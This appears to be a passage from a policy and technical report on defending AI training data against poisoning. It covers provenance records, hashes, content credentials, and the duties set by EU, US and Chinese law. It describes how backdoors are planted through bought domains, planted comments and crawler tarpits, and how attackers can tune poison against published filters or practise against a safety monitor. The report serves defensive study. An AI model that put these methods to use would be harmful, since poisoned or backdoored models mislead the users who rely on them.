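Two good answers to the same question rarely use the same words, so a developer can't combine several language models by counting votes for whole answers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) has the models vote on each token instead. The researchers divided a preference dataset, which contains pairs of better and worse answers for post-training, among 20 copies of a model with 1 billion parameters. They poisoned 10% of the dataset to make the model mention a chosen subject. For one subject, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model trained on all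 the data and 1.5% of the time against the 20 models voting together.

The guarantee covers far less poison than that, at most 10 added items even when all 20 models agree on a token. The drop to 1.5% is therefore an experimental result that a cleverer attacker might reverse. Dividing only the preference data also doesn't protect against poisoned web pages if all 20 models start from the same pretrained model.

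## What records of origin can and cannot prove

Filters and model checks look for signs of poison in the data or in the finished model. A developer can also ask where a page came from and what has happened to it since, which doesn't require anyone to recognise an error. For the mechanic's page about bicycle brakes, a complete record of origin would cover four things:

- who published the page, which usually means who controlled the web address
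- which bytes a crawler saved, and when
- what the developer did to those bytes afterwards, such as removing menus or having a model rewrite the text
- on what permission the developer used the page, such as a licence or the site's robots.txt file on that day.

A developer may have one of these records without the others. For example, it may have a licence for the page and still not know whether somebody altered it last week. None of these records shows whether the page's advice about brakes is right.

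### Hashes and signatures

Some image datasets now publish hashes, which are short, fixed-length numbers that serve as fingerprints for files of any size. With the widely used SHA-256, changing a single letter of a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

On the web, this strictness would discard much usable data. The researchers who bought lapsed domains also compared downloads of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, from 2018 and 2023. About 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as before. A developer who checked hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what was available, although most had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but it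 gives little protection because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it.

An attacker who can replace both a file and its published hash can make the two match. Digital signatures make this harder. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly these bytes, but that person may have been dishonest or may have stolen the key.

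One hash can cover a whole dataset. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes how to do this for sound recordings with a Merkle tree. The software hashes each recording together with its label, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. Changing any label changes the root. The developer can publish the root in a log that nobody can edit later, and the training software refuses to start if the data doesn't match it. Proving that one item belongs to a set of N items takes about log₂ N hashes. For the 9.7 billion documents that the Olmo team had left after deduplication, that is

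log₂(9,700,000,000) ≈ 33.2, so 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

In the same design, each stage of processing signs its output before the next stage uses it, so an insider could not change labels between stages without being detected. The guidance from the NSA and partner agencies also recommends signatures and provenance tracking. Both protect well against tampering in storage. But poisoned web pages usually arrive before the developer signs anything, so the poisoned data gets signed too.

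### Signed content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main standard for attaching signed records to individual files. In an example from C2PA (2026), a camera collects statements about itself and a photograph, including hashes of the image data. It lists these statements in a "claim", signs the claim, and stores everything in the image file as a manifest, also called a Content Credential. Editing software that supports the standard adds a new manifest and keeps the old one. Anyone who receives the file can check the signatures and see who signed.

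Trust in a provenance record depends on who signed it. Under C2PA's principles, its specifications should cover only whether provenance data belongs to the file, has the correct form and is free from tampering, not whether the data is "good" or "bad".

Even the protection against tampering is partial. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the hash does not cover an "exclusion range", a part of the file that someone can change without the check failing. The paper argues that a provenance system should detect changes anywhere in the file, including in other metadata, and criticises some of C2PA's supporters for overstating what the technology does.

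Captions are a bigger problem for training data. An image model learns from a picture and its caption together, but the caption often comes from the surrounding web page, which the picture's credential doesn't cover. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes that credentials are evidence about how someone produced a file, while the caption and the event shown still need separate confirmation. An attacker could put a false caption under a photograph with a valid credential. An artist could also apply Nightshade to a picture and then sign it, and the signature would be valid for the altered version.

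Support for the standard is growing. Leica released the first consumer camera with it in October 2023, and Adobe and several makers of image generators now attach credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that TikTok announced in July 2026 that it was joining C2PA's steering committee. But credentials are voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. Developers can therefore infer almost nothing about a picture from a missing credential, and if they accepted only pictures with credentials, they would exclude most pictures on the web. C2PA allows software to recover a lost manifest by using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the content to look it up in a database.

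Credentials for text are newer. Version 2.4 of the standard defines three ways to attach them, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation for a software library from Encypher, a company that helped write the text rules. A publisher can add invisible characters to the end of the text, put a marked block in a comment or file header, or place the manifest or a link to it in a web page's code. Curation strips out a page's code, so a developer would have to check credentials stored there before extracting the text. Rewriting the text with a model would break the link between any of these credentials and the words that enter training.

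A credential can also record permission. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) defines a signed statement of whether anyone may use a file for data mining or AI training. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, this assertion has replaced C2PA's own earlier versions. Unlike robots.txt, which applies to a location on a website, the statement stays with the file when somebody copies it elsewhere. An upload that removes the credential also removes any refusal it contains.

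### Four attacks and the records that would expose them

The table applies these records to planted comments, to the tools that feed crawlers junk, and to two of the routes into a dataset described earlier.

| Case | Record that could expose it | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker buys an expired domain and replaces its pictures | A hash of each original picture | Nobody made a hash before the attacker took over |
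| Someone vandalises a Wikipedia article just before the snapshot | The capture time, compared with the article's public edit history | Editors never notice the vandalism |
| A stranger adds a comment to somebody else's page | A record of who wrote each part of the page, or an earlier capture without the comment | The page's code doesn't mark comments, and no earlier capture exists |
| A site owner sends junk to crawlers | The permission record, if the owner had banned crawlers | The owner allowed crawling |

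A hash would not help with the Wikipedia edit, because it would only confirm that the developer's copy matches the official snapshot, vandalism included. Waiting would help more. About half of editors' reverts on English Wikipedia came within five minutes of the edit, and 90% came within a day. Holding each snapshot for a day instead of five minutes, then applying the editors' corrections, would therefore leave about a fifth as much of the vandalism that editors eventually revert. A developer who trains months later could get much of the same benefit alone by checking whether editors reverted the captured version soon afterwards.

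A record of the publisher can mislead when a stranger has planted a comment on the page. The address belongs to a real newspaper or blog, and if the site signs its pages, the signature also covers the comment. Only a record of origin for each part of the page would separate the comment from the publisher's own text.

A site that serves junk to crawlers is the hardest case because the owner controls the domain, the crawler accurately saves what the server sent, and the hash matches. Obeying robots.txt keeps the junk out only if the owner has banned crawlers, and the Poison Fountain feed shows them no ban. The developer could compare the saved page with what an ordinary visitor sees, but this would require disguising the crawler, and many honest pages also change between visits.

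*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a similar case in which the owner doesn't want to deceive honest users. A hypothetical company alters driving videos so that models can't learn from them, then releases them with a SHA-256 hash that recipients can use to check the files. Registered researchers can get a method for undoing the alteration. For everyone else, the hash correctly confirms that the data is intact, although the company has made it useless for training.

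### How complete dataset records are

Hashes and credentials describe individual files, so outsiders mostly depend on documentation to find out how a developer collected and processed a whole dataset. "Datasheets for datasets", proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, are written answers to standard questions about a dataset's purpose, contents and collection. Dataset nutrition labels summarise similar information. Croissant is a machine-readable format for recording it, and *CroissantMiner* (2026) describes a tool that extracts and validates Croissant records automatically.

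Software companies also use bills of materials, which list a program's components, and some now extend them to AI. *TAIBOM* (2025) examines how well existing formats would help someone investigate poisoning. SPDX can store a checksum, a fingerprint like a hash, for each file, but has no structured way to record a dataset's versions or ancestry. CycloneDX can list versions as separate components, but has no systematic way to show how one led to another or which model used which. Model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models, don't track dataset versions at all. *TAIBOM* proposes signed declarations to fill these gaps, so its comparison concentrates on what the other formats lack.

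Many records are missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and datasets. Only 7.1% named a training dataset in their metadata. Of 3,338 datasets, 34.7% had no README file describing them and 96.5% had no licence file, though some may have stated a licence elsewhere. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found dataset information in 39.35% of about 98,000 bills of materials generated for models on the same site. The two studies looked at different collections, which may explain much of the gap. Only 7.7% of the models in the larger study had received a "like" from a user, so its low figure partly reflects uploads that hardly anyone uses.

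Well-known datasets can have poor records too. *VIDS* (2026) scored four established medical imaging datasets, and provenance was their weakest category, averaging 0.4 out of 5. Three of them did not record who labelled each image, when, or with what tool. *VIDS* used its own proposed standard and acknowledges that no earlier standard had required these details. The missing records still matter for poisoning, because label flipping is hard to investigate if nobody knows who assigned a label.

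Existing documentation can also be wrong or incomplete. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two datasets whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, although their methods sections showed otherwise. An auditor could catch the contradiction only because both accounts were public. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative's finding that widely used datasets often have ambiguous or missing information about licences and sources.

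Examining a finished model can't settle which data it was trained on. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model may have memorised a text without reproducing it, and that the same text may appear in several sources. Even with a list of training data, an auditor has to establish that the developer used everything on the list and that the list leaves nothing out. Establishing that nothing was left out is much harder, because the auditor would need to guess what to test for.

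*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way to prove either that a developer used certain data or that it did not. Most earlier statistical methods could only provide evidence that data was used, and full cryptographic proofs of training require a lot of computation. *Training Witnesses* reduces the computation by checking random samples. If such a method worked at commercial scale, a developer could prove that it had excluded a known source of poison, but it would still need to know which sources to exclude.

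### Using origin without judging content

A developer can treat some sources as riskier than others before anyone reads a page. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where strangers can post without an account. By their counts, about 3.4% of crawled pages have comments and 23% of those accept such posts, so the measure would affect about

0.034 × 0.23 ≈ 0.0078, or 0.8% of pages.

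That is a small loss. A more precise approach is to separate comments from the main article, then delete the comments or filter them more strictly. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found, so software that recognised its usual layouts would cover most cases. Forums are harder to handle because they consist entirely of visitors' posts and developers value them as training data.

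Graf and colleagues also propose comparing captures of the same page over time and flagging any with new comments. The comparison could also reveal a domain whose content changed suddenly after a sale. But active pages gain honest comments every day, so a change is only a reason to inspect the page more closely.

According to Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, the NSA and its partners recommend checking whether information from a web crawl also appears on other websites. This check makes an attack through a single site harder. It is weak against the Pravda network, which can repeat a claim on about 150 sites, unless the developer knows that the sites belong together and counts them as one.

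Ranking whole websites by reputation also has drawbacks. Many careful news outlets block AI crawlers, so the most trusted sources may be missing from the data. Graf and colleagues warn that an attacker could more easily flood a language that has little text online. Such languages probably also have fewer established sites, so a strict list of trusted sites could remove most of the text a model needs to learn them.

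A simpler method, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is to exclude sites publicly identified as serving poison. But blocking the Poison Fountain feed's address would not stop other sites from passing on its output under their own names, and it would not affect copies on GitHub.

A developer also cannot find these copies by comparing their hashes with those of known samples, because the feed's text is different each time. Zhang and colleagues had to rely on crawl records to identify the feed's output. They used similar records to trace the one Nepenthes page they found in FineWeb. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's capture to the second. If FineWeb's makers had deleted the address and capture time, the page would have been much harder to trace.

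### Openness and security

Public records help outsiders find poison, but they can also help an attacker place it. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects such as Olmo and FineWeb reveal their exact sources and share their filtering software. An attacker can choose sites that a project has used before and test planted text on a copy of its filters. Wikipedia's predictable snapshot schedule can also help an attacker decide when to plant text.

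It is unclear how much this helps attackers in practice. When Graf and colleagues used feedback from Olmo's public filters to improve planted comments, the comments' survival rate did not rise significantly. An attacker writing whole pages would have more control and might do better. Attackers can also guess without a published list that most developers use Common Crawl and Wikipedia, so keeping the list secret would probably protect less than it seems to.

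Outsiders cannot check a closed developer's training data. Zhang and colleagues could show that faulty code passes the StarCoder2 filters, and that a tarpit page had reached FineWeb, only because both projects had published enough to examine.

Anthropic's experiment with data that passed a safety screen showed how useful repeated practice against a monitor can be, so a developer has good reason to keep its current monitor private. It also has good reason to keep the exact times of future crawls private. A list of past sources is less sensitive. A released model's training set is already fixed, so publishing its sources can't help anyone poison that model, though it may help them poison the next one.

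Developers also have options between full publication and secrecy. Shen and colleagues describe "membership access", in which anyone can submit a document and learn whether the training set contains it. An artist could look for a picture and a researcher could look for Pravda articles without seeing the rest of the data. An attacker could also learn which planted pages had got through, so a developer might limit the number of queries. Alternatively, a developer could publish a Merkle root of its source list before training and the list itself a year later. The delay would make the list less useful to attackers, and auditors could use the root to check that the developer had not edited the list in the meantime.

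## What laws and standards require of developers

Keeping records of where training data came from is mostly voluntary, but several laws now require some records. Of the laws compared here, only the EU's AI Act expressly mentions data poisoning, in a rule for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. That rule will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Developers of general-purpose models, like the ones behind chatbots, generally have to disclose something about their training data's origin, but none of these laws requires them to show that the data has not been poisoned.

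### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) covers companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. Its strictest rules on training data apply to the "provider" of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it under its own name. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Safety components of products such as medical devices can also be high-risk, under Annex I.

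Article 10 requires the provider to have data governance practices that suit the system's purpose, including for how it collects, labels and cleans data and establishes where the data came from. The data must be relevant and representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Article 10 does not mention poisoning, but false data is still an error when someone has planted it deliberately. A provider that ignored obvious signs of poisoning would struggle to show that its data was as free of errors as possible.

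Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pretrained components ("model poisoning").

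The reference to pretrained components matters because many providers will build on another company's general-purpose model. A firm that sells a hiring tool built on such a model did not choose the web pages in the model's training data and usually can't see them, but Article 15(5) still makes the firm responsible for taking appropriate measures. Article 25 helps somewhat by requiring the firm's supplier to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

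*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) concludes that the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules require AI systems to be resilient against disruptions to their performance. Ordinary performance tests would not be enough to show this resilience, since a backdoored model can score normally until somebody uses the trigger. But the Act doesn't specify which other tests a provider should run.

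The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027 and Annex I systems until 2 August 2028. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the change took effect on 27 July. The Omnibus also added fines for breaking the duty in Article 25.

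Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could keep using a hiring tool released in 2027 that never met Article 15(5). Retraining the tool on new web data might count as a significant change, but its provider could argue that the design was the same.

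Some providers may also meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements. If a high-risk system satisfies that law's essential requirements, regulators will treat it as meeting those cybersecurity requirements to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration covers them. How well this protects against poisoning will depend on whether the declaration covers training data or only ordinary software security.

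### The standards that could define "appropriate"

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard (one that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal), regulators presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026).

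By then only one harmonised standard was available, EN 18286:2026 on quality management. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October. The standard covers how a provider organises and documents its work, so following it creates no presumption that the provider has met Article 15(5). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 standards still in development, including a draft on dataset quality and governance intended to support Article 10.

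CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, written to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, is the draft standard that matters most for poisoning. It has separate requirements for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, and a clause on "poisoning resistance testing". Providers would also have to document the threats they identified, the measures they chose and the tests they ran.

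By its own terms, the draft does not guarantee protection against every attack. A provider may replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable because filters and scanners often miss poison. But if regulators let "not reasonably attainable" mean merely expensive, providers could avoid the hardest tests.

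National standards bodies began reviewing the draft in May 2026, and its listed publication date is 12 January 2027. The draft carries a warning that nobody should refer to it as a European Standard yet. To speed up delayed AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote if the review is favourable and address reviewers' comments in the next version. If they use this measure here, a weakness that reviewers found in the poisoning tests could remain in the first edition.

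Outsiders have also struggled to follow the process. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The process matters for poisoning because the standard will probably determine how much testing most providers do.

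### General-purpose models trained on web data

The Act's rules for general-purpose models depend partly on how much computation the developer used in training. A common estimate for language models is

C = 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The table shows how large a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to be to reach the main legal thresholds, including one in American state law.

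| Operations | Legal significance | Parameters needed with 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | The Commission's guidelines treat it as a sign that a model is general-purpose | 1.1 billion |
| 10²⁵ | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk | 111 billion |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply | 1.1 trillion |

The thresholds are meant to identify capable models rather than easily poisoned ones. By this formula, the largest model in the 250-document study took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, so it would fall below all three thresholds.

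Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models of any size. They must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the type and origin of the training data, how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and any measures for detecting unsuitable data sources.

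Article 53 comes nearest to addressing poisoning through Annex XI, which requires developers to describe their measures for detecting unsuitable data sources. A website known to serve poisoned text is clearly an unsuitable source, but Annex XI sets no minimum for these measures. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani) provides a form for this documentation, which makes compliance easier but does not set a minimum either.

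The developer must also give companies that build on its model a shorter set of information, including where the data came from and how it was curated. This helps the firm with the hiring tool only a little. The firm could learn that a model was trained on Common Crawl and that its developer removed duplicates, and still not know whether the training data contained a backdoor.

Finally, the developer must publish a summary of the training content, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. In it, the developer names the large public datasets it used. If it ran its own crawler, it also lists the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Small companies can give a shorter list. A developer that uses Common Crawl as a public dataset can name it without listing domains, so a researcher could not tell from the summary whether a particular poisoned site was included. The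 template has a field for the removal of illegal content but none for poisoning.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the Annex XI documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption makes little difference to outsiders for a project like Olmo 3, which publishes its data and code anyway. But a company can also qualify by releasing only the model's parameters and basic information about its design and use, while keeping its filtering methods private.

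These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models released earlier have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to request information, examine models and order recalls. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began on that date. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

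A developer below the systemic-risk threshold must therefore be able to explain how it collected and filtered its web data. Under these provisions, it does not have to scan the finished model for triggers, measure how much known poison gets through its filters, or keep the address of every page. It also has no general duty to remove poison it finds or to warn other developers who downloaded the same pages.

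### The largest models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model against attacks and misuse, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

It is uncertain whether Article 55's cybersecurity requirement covers planted web pages. These pages can alter a model's behaviour, which is a security problem in the ordinary sense. But Article 55, unlike Article 15, does not mention data poisoning, and a planted page reaches the model without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. The duty to assess systemic risks is a firmer basis for requiring developers to address planted pages. If a backdoor could let an outsider control millions of copies of an agent, the developer would have to consider that danger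 however the backdoor got there.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its drafters assumed that the security part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the code must take certain security measures, including "checking training data for indications of tampering".

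*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) places this check under insider threats, which it defines as hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources inside the organisation, along with accidental leaks. A stranger who posts comments on a blog has no such access. A thorough check might find the stranger's comments too, but a signatory could plausibly check only for changes made after the data arrived.

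The Code requires signatories to plan for outside attackers at least as capable as a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation and start with no access to the company. Keeping such a team out of the company's network would not stop the company from downloading poisoned data itself. For example, an attacker can poison an image dataset by buying lapsed domains, without a break-in or a large budget.

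The security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption makes much more sense for theft than for poisoning, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but a weak model can still harm the people who use it. Article 55 has no such exemption, so it is unclear how much protection the law requires for these models.

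Elsewhere, the Code gives "filtering and cleaning training data" as one example of a safety measure. Signatories choose the measures that suit the risk, so filtering is not a fixed requirement. The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk does not include poisoning, but the list is open-ended and includes "misalignment with human intent", which a backdoor could cause.

A signatory to the Code could reasonably conclude that ordinary planted propaganda falls outside "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code defines this risk as enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Planted propaganda might seem to fit that definition, but a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker model can repeat a false claim just as well.

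If a signatory discovered a backdoor after release, it might have to update the safety report that it gives the AI Office. The Code requires an update when something seriously undermines the company's reasons for considering the model safe, and gives "near misses" as an example. The update would go to the regulator, so it would not necessarily help another developer who had trained on the same poisoned pages.

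Following the Code doesn't create a presumption of compliance, as the European Parliament and Council of the European Union noted when they adopted the Omnibus. Only a harmonised standard can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. The Commission has started to use its powers in other ways, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

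### California, New York and China

American states have mostly required developers to publish information, while China has set numerical limits on bad training data.

| Instrument | Who must comply | Most relevant duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to the public in California, with a few exceptions | Publish a summary of the training data, including sources, collection dates and cleaning | In force since 1 January 2026 |
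| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework that covers protection of unreleased parameters | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of models above the same threshold | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
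| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Use lawful sources and improve the truth and accuracy of training data | In force since 15 August 2023 |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | The same companies, though the standard is formally voluntary | Check training data for illegal and harmful content | In force since 1 November 2025 |

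None of the three American laws mentions data poisoning. AB 2013 is the most relevant to web data because it has no size threshold. A developer must state whether it cleaned or modified its datasets and for what purpose, but a sentence or two would probably be enough. The law does not require developers to clean their data or report how well the cleaning worked.

SB 53 is stricter about security but covers far fewer companies. Those companies must describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model parameters from unauthorised modification. Poisoned web pages probably fall outside this requirement, because the developer's own authorised training run changes the parameters. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a backdoor found during testing would not normally count. The RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely and has much the same gap.

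China's rules set more detailed requirements for the data itself. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document that the later standard builds on, developers should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. People should check at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, and at least 96% of them must pass. Software should check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The standard is voluntary, but companies have to pass a government review before launching many public services, and officials use these requirements in that review.

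The limits suit the problem they address, which is mostly content that the Chinese government prohibits. They are much too loose for backdoors. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are among 9.7 billion, the number that the Olmo team had left after removing duplicates. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains even one is about

4,000 × 250 ÷ 9,700,000,000 ≈ 0.0001, or 1 in 9,700.

Even if the checkers found a poisoned document, the dataset could pass, because the standard allows 160 failures in the sample. The software check would cover about 25 of the 250 poisoned documents, but would flag them only if the tool recognised the poison.

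The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a 2024 document from the committee behind these requirements, lists poisoned training data as a risk. The framework is guidance, however, and sets no comparable limit on poisoned data.

### What official guidance adds

The binding texts use words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", so developers and auditors have to look elsewhere for practical steps. NIST's voluntary 2025 taxonomy recommends that publishers of datasets made up of web addresses provide hashes, and that developers check each download against them. It also recommends filtering, though it acknowledges that poison may be very difficult to find in a large dataset. The hash check is a sensible minimum for image lists, but it can't detect poison that was on a page from the start.

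The guidance that the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners published in May 2025 is also voluntary. It goes further on handling data after it arrives, with advice on signatures, access controls, secure storage and repeated risk assessments. It also suggests that organisations ask suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no known malicious data. A company selling a small medical dataset could do this, but Common Crawl, a nonprofit that releases about 2 billion items at a time for free, hardly could. Such a certificate would also cover only known malicious data, and most of the poison that matters is unknown.

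ETSI, another European standards body, offers the most useful advice for web data in EN 304 223, a voluntary standard for the security of AI systems. The standard is based on a British government code of practice from January 2025. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so developers who follow it are not presumed to comply with the Act.

EN 304 223 treats it as likely that a developer will discover poison only after training, if at all. Developers who use public data should therefore document where they got it and how they used it, recording at least each item's source, such as the address of a scraped page, and the date and time they obtained it. If somebody later reports a poisoned site, the developer can check whether the training data includes pages from that site. Such records give "appropriate" a practical meaning that doesn't depend on detecting poison in advance.

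### A developer using a new Common Crawl release

Suppose a company in Lyon adds the latest Common Crawl release to its older data and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes

6 × 30,000,000,000 × 15,000,000,000,000 = 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

The model is general-purpose under the EU AI Act but below the threshold for systemic risk. The company plans to sell access to it in Europe and California without releasing its parameters. The company therefore has to prepare the documentation and public summary required by Article 53 of the Act, and publish the training data summary required by California's AB 2013. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply.

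An auditor who wanted to know whether the company had taken reasonable care against poisoning could ask for much more:

- the name of the Common Crawl release, the download date, and a hash of every file made when it arrived
- the address and capture time of each page that entered training, kept with the text through every stage of processing
- the version and settings of each filter, with the number of pages before and after it
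- the company's assessment of risky sources, such as comment sections, domains that recently changed hands and sites known to serve poison
- results from running known types of poison through the filters, together with ordinary pages for comparison
- signed copies of the data between stages, and a log of who could change it
- tests of the finished model for triggers and for false claims on subjects that few sources cover
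- a written plan for responding to reports of poison, including which earlier version of the model the company could go back to.

The page records are probably the most valuable item on the list, and they are cheap to keep. At 200 bytes each, records for 9.7 billion documents would take up

200 × 9,700,000,000 = 1.94 trillion bytes,

or about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Deduplication creates a complication. If the software finds the same article on five sites and keeps one copy, the company should record all five addresses. Otherwise a report about one of the other four sites would not lead it to the text.

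The auditor should also test the records. The auditor can pick 50 passages at random from the training set and ask the company to trace each to its original page, or name several sites that have openly served poisoned pages and ask how many of those pages ended up in the set. If the company needs three weeks to answer, its records are of little use in an emergency.

Checklists can miss this difference. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a guide to the high-risk rules, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether a provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could answer yes even if its filters let through most faulty code, as the StarCoder2 filters did, so the auditor needs to see the test results as well as confirmation that the tests took place.

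The only items on the list that Article 53 clearly requires from the company are descriptions of its sources and filtering methods. Most of the rest comes from voluntary guidance and the research covered earlier. A customer that builds a hiring tool on the model after the high-risk rules start will need some of the same evidence for its own compliance. Customers could therefore use contracts to push developers of general-purpose models to keep better records before any law requires it.

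### Whether developers should have a stricter duty

The best argument for a stricter duty is that nobody else can check the training data for poison. Users can't inspect it, and a company that builds on a closed model usually can't either. The developer has the raw pages, the filters and the earlier versions of the model. Competition won't necessarily make the developer careful, because poison can leave test scores unchanged, as happened in the experiment with medical misinformation.

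A duty to guarantee clean data would nevertheless be impossible to meet. Suppose a fraction p of the documents are poisoned. To be 95% sure of finding at least one in a random sample, a developer has to check about

n = 3 ÷ p documents.

For 250 poisoned documents among 9.7 billion, n is about 116 million. Checking that many documents at one minute each would take about 970 people a year of 2,000 working hours. This assumes that the checkers recognise poison whenever they see it, which is unrealistic for subtle errors and for poison like that in *Winter Soldier*, which never shows the planted behaviour. Software could check more documents, but a clean result would not prove that the data contained no poison.

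Small developers would find a demanding duty hardest to afford, because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. An audit that cost €500,000 would add 0.05% to a €1 billion training budget but 10% to a €5 million one. EU law already makes some allowance for this by limiting fines for small and medium-sized companies under the high-risk rules to the lower of the two maximum amounts. The Omnibus extended that treatment to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies.

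Outsiders can look for poisoned pages only in published data. If the law punished developers for every poisoned page outsiders found, it would mainly punish those who publish their training data and give them a reason to stop publishing it.

Exempting small developers completely would be a mistake, though. The number of documents needed to plant a simple backdoor barely changes with model size, and a small model can do serious harm if a hospital or bank relies on it. A threshold based on computing power makes sense for dangers that come from advanced capabilities. For poisoning, the care a developer takes should depend more on how many people use the model and how important the decisions they make with it are.

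The evidence supports a duty to keep usable records and act on them. This duty could require developers of widely used models to keep a record of the source and capture time of every web page they collect, test their filters against known poison, and investigate credible reports within a fixed period. It could also require them to tell the maintainers of a public dataset when they find poison in it, since other developers may have downloaded the same pages. A developer who did all this would not be liable for poison that nobody could reasonably have recognised.

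Record-keeping would let developers find the source of a poisoning attack much faster once someone noticed it, and regulators could check compliance without judging whether billions of pages are true. It would do little for people harmed before anyone noticed the attack, since a company could keep perfect records of a badly poisoned dataset. Detailed results from filter tests could help attackers choose what to plant, so developers should give those to the regulator in confidence and publish only a general account.

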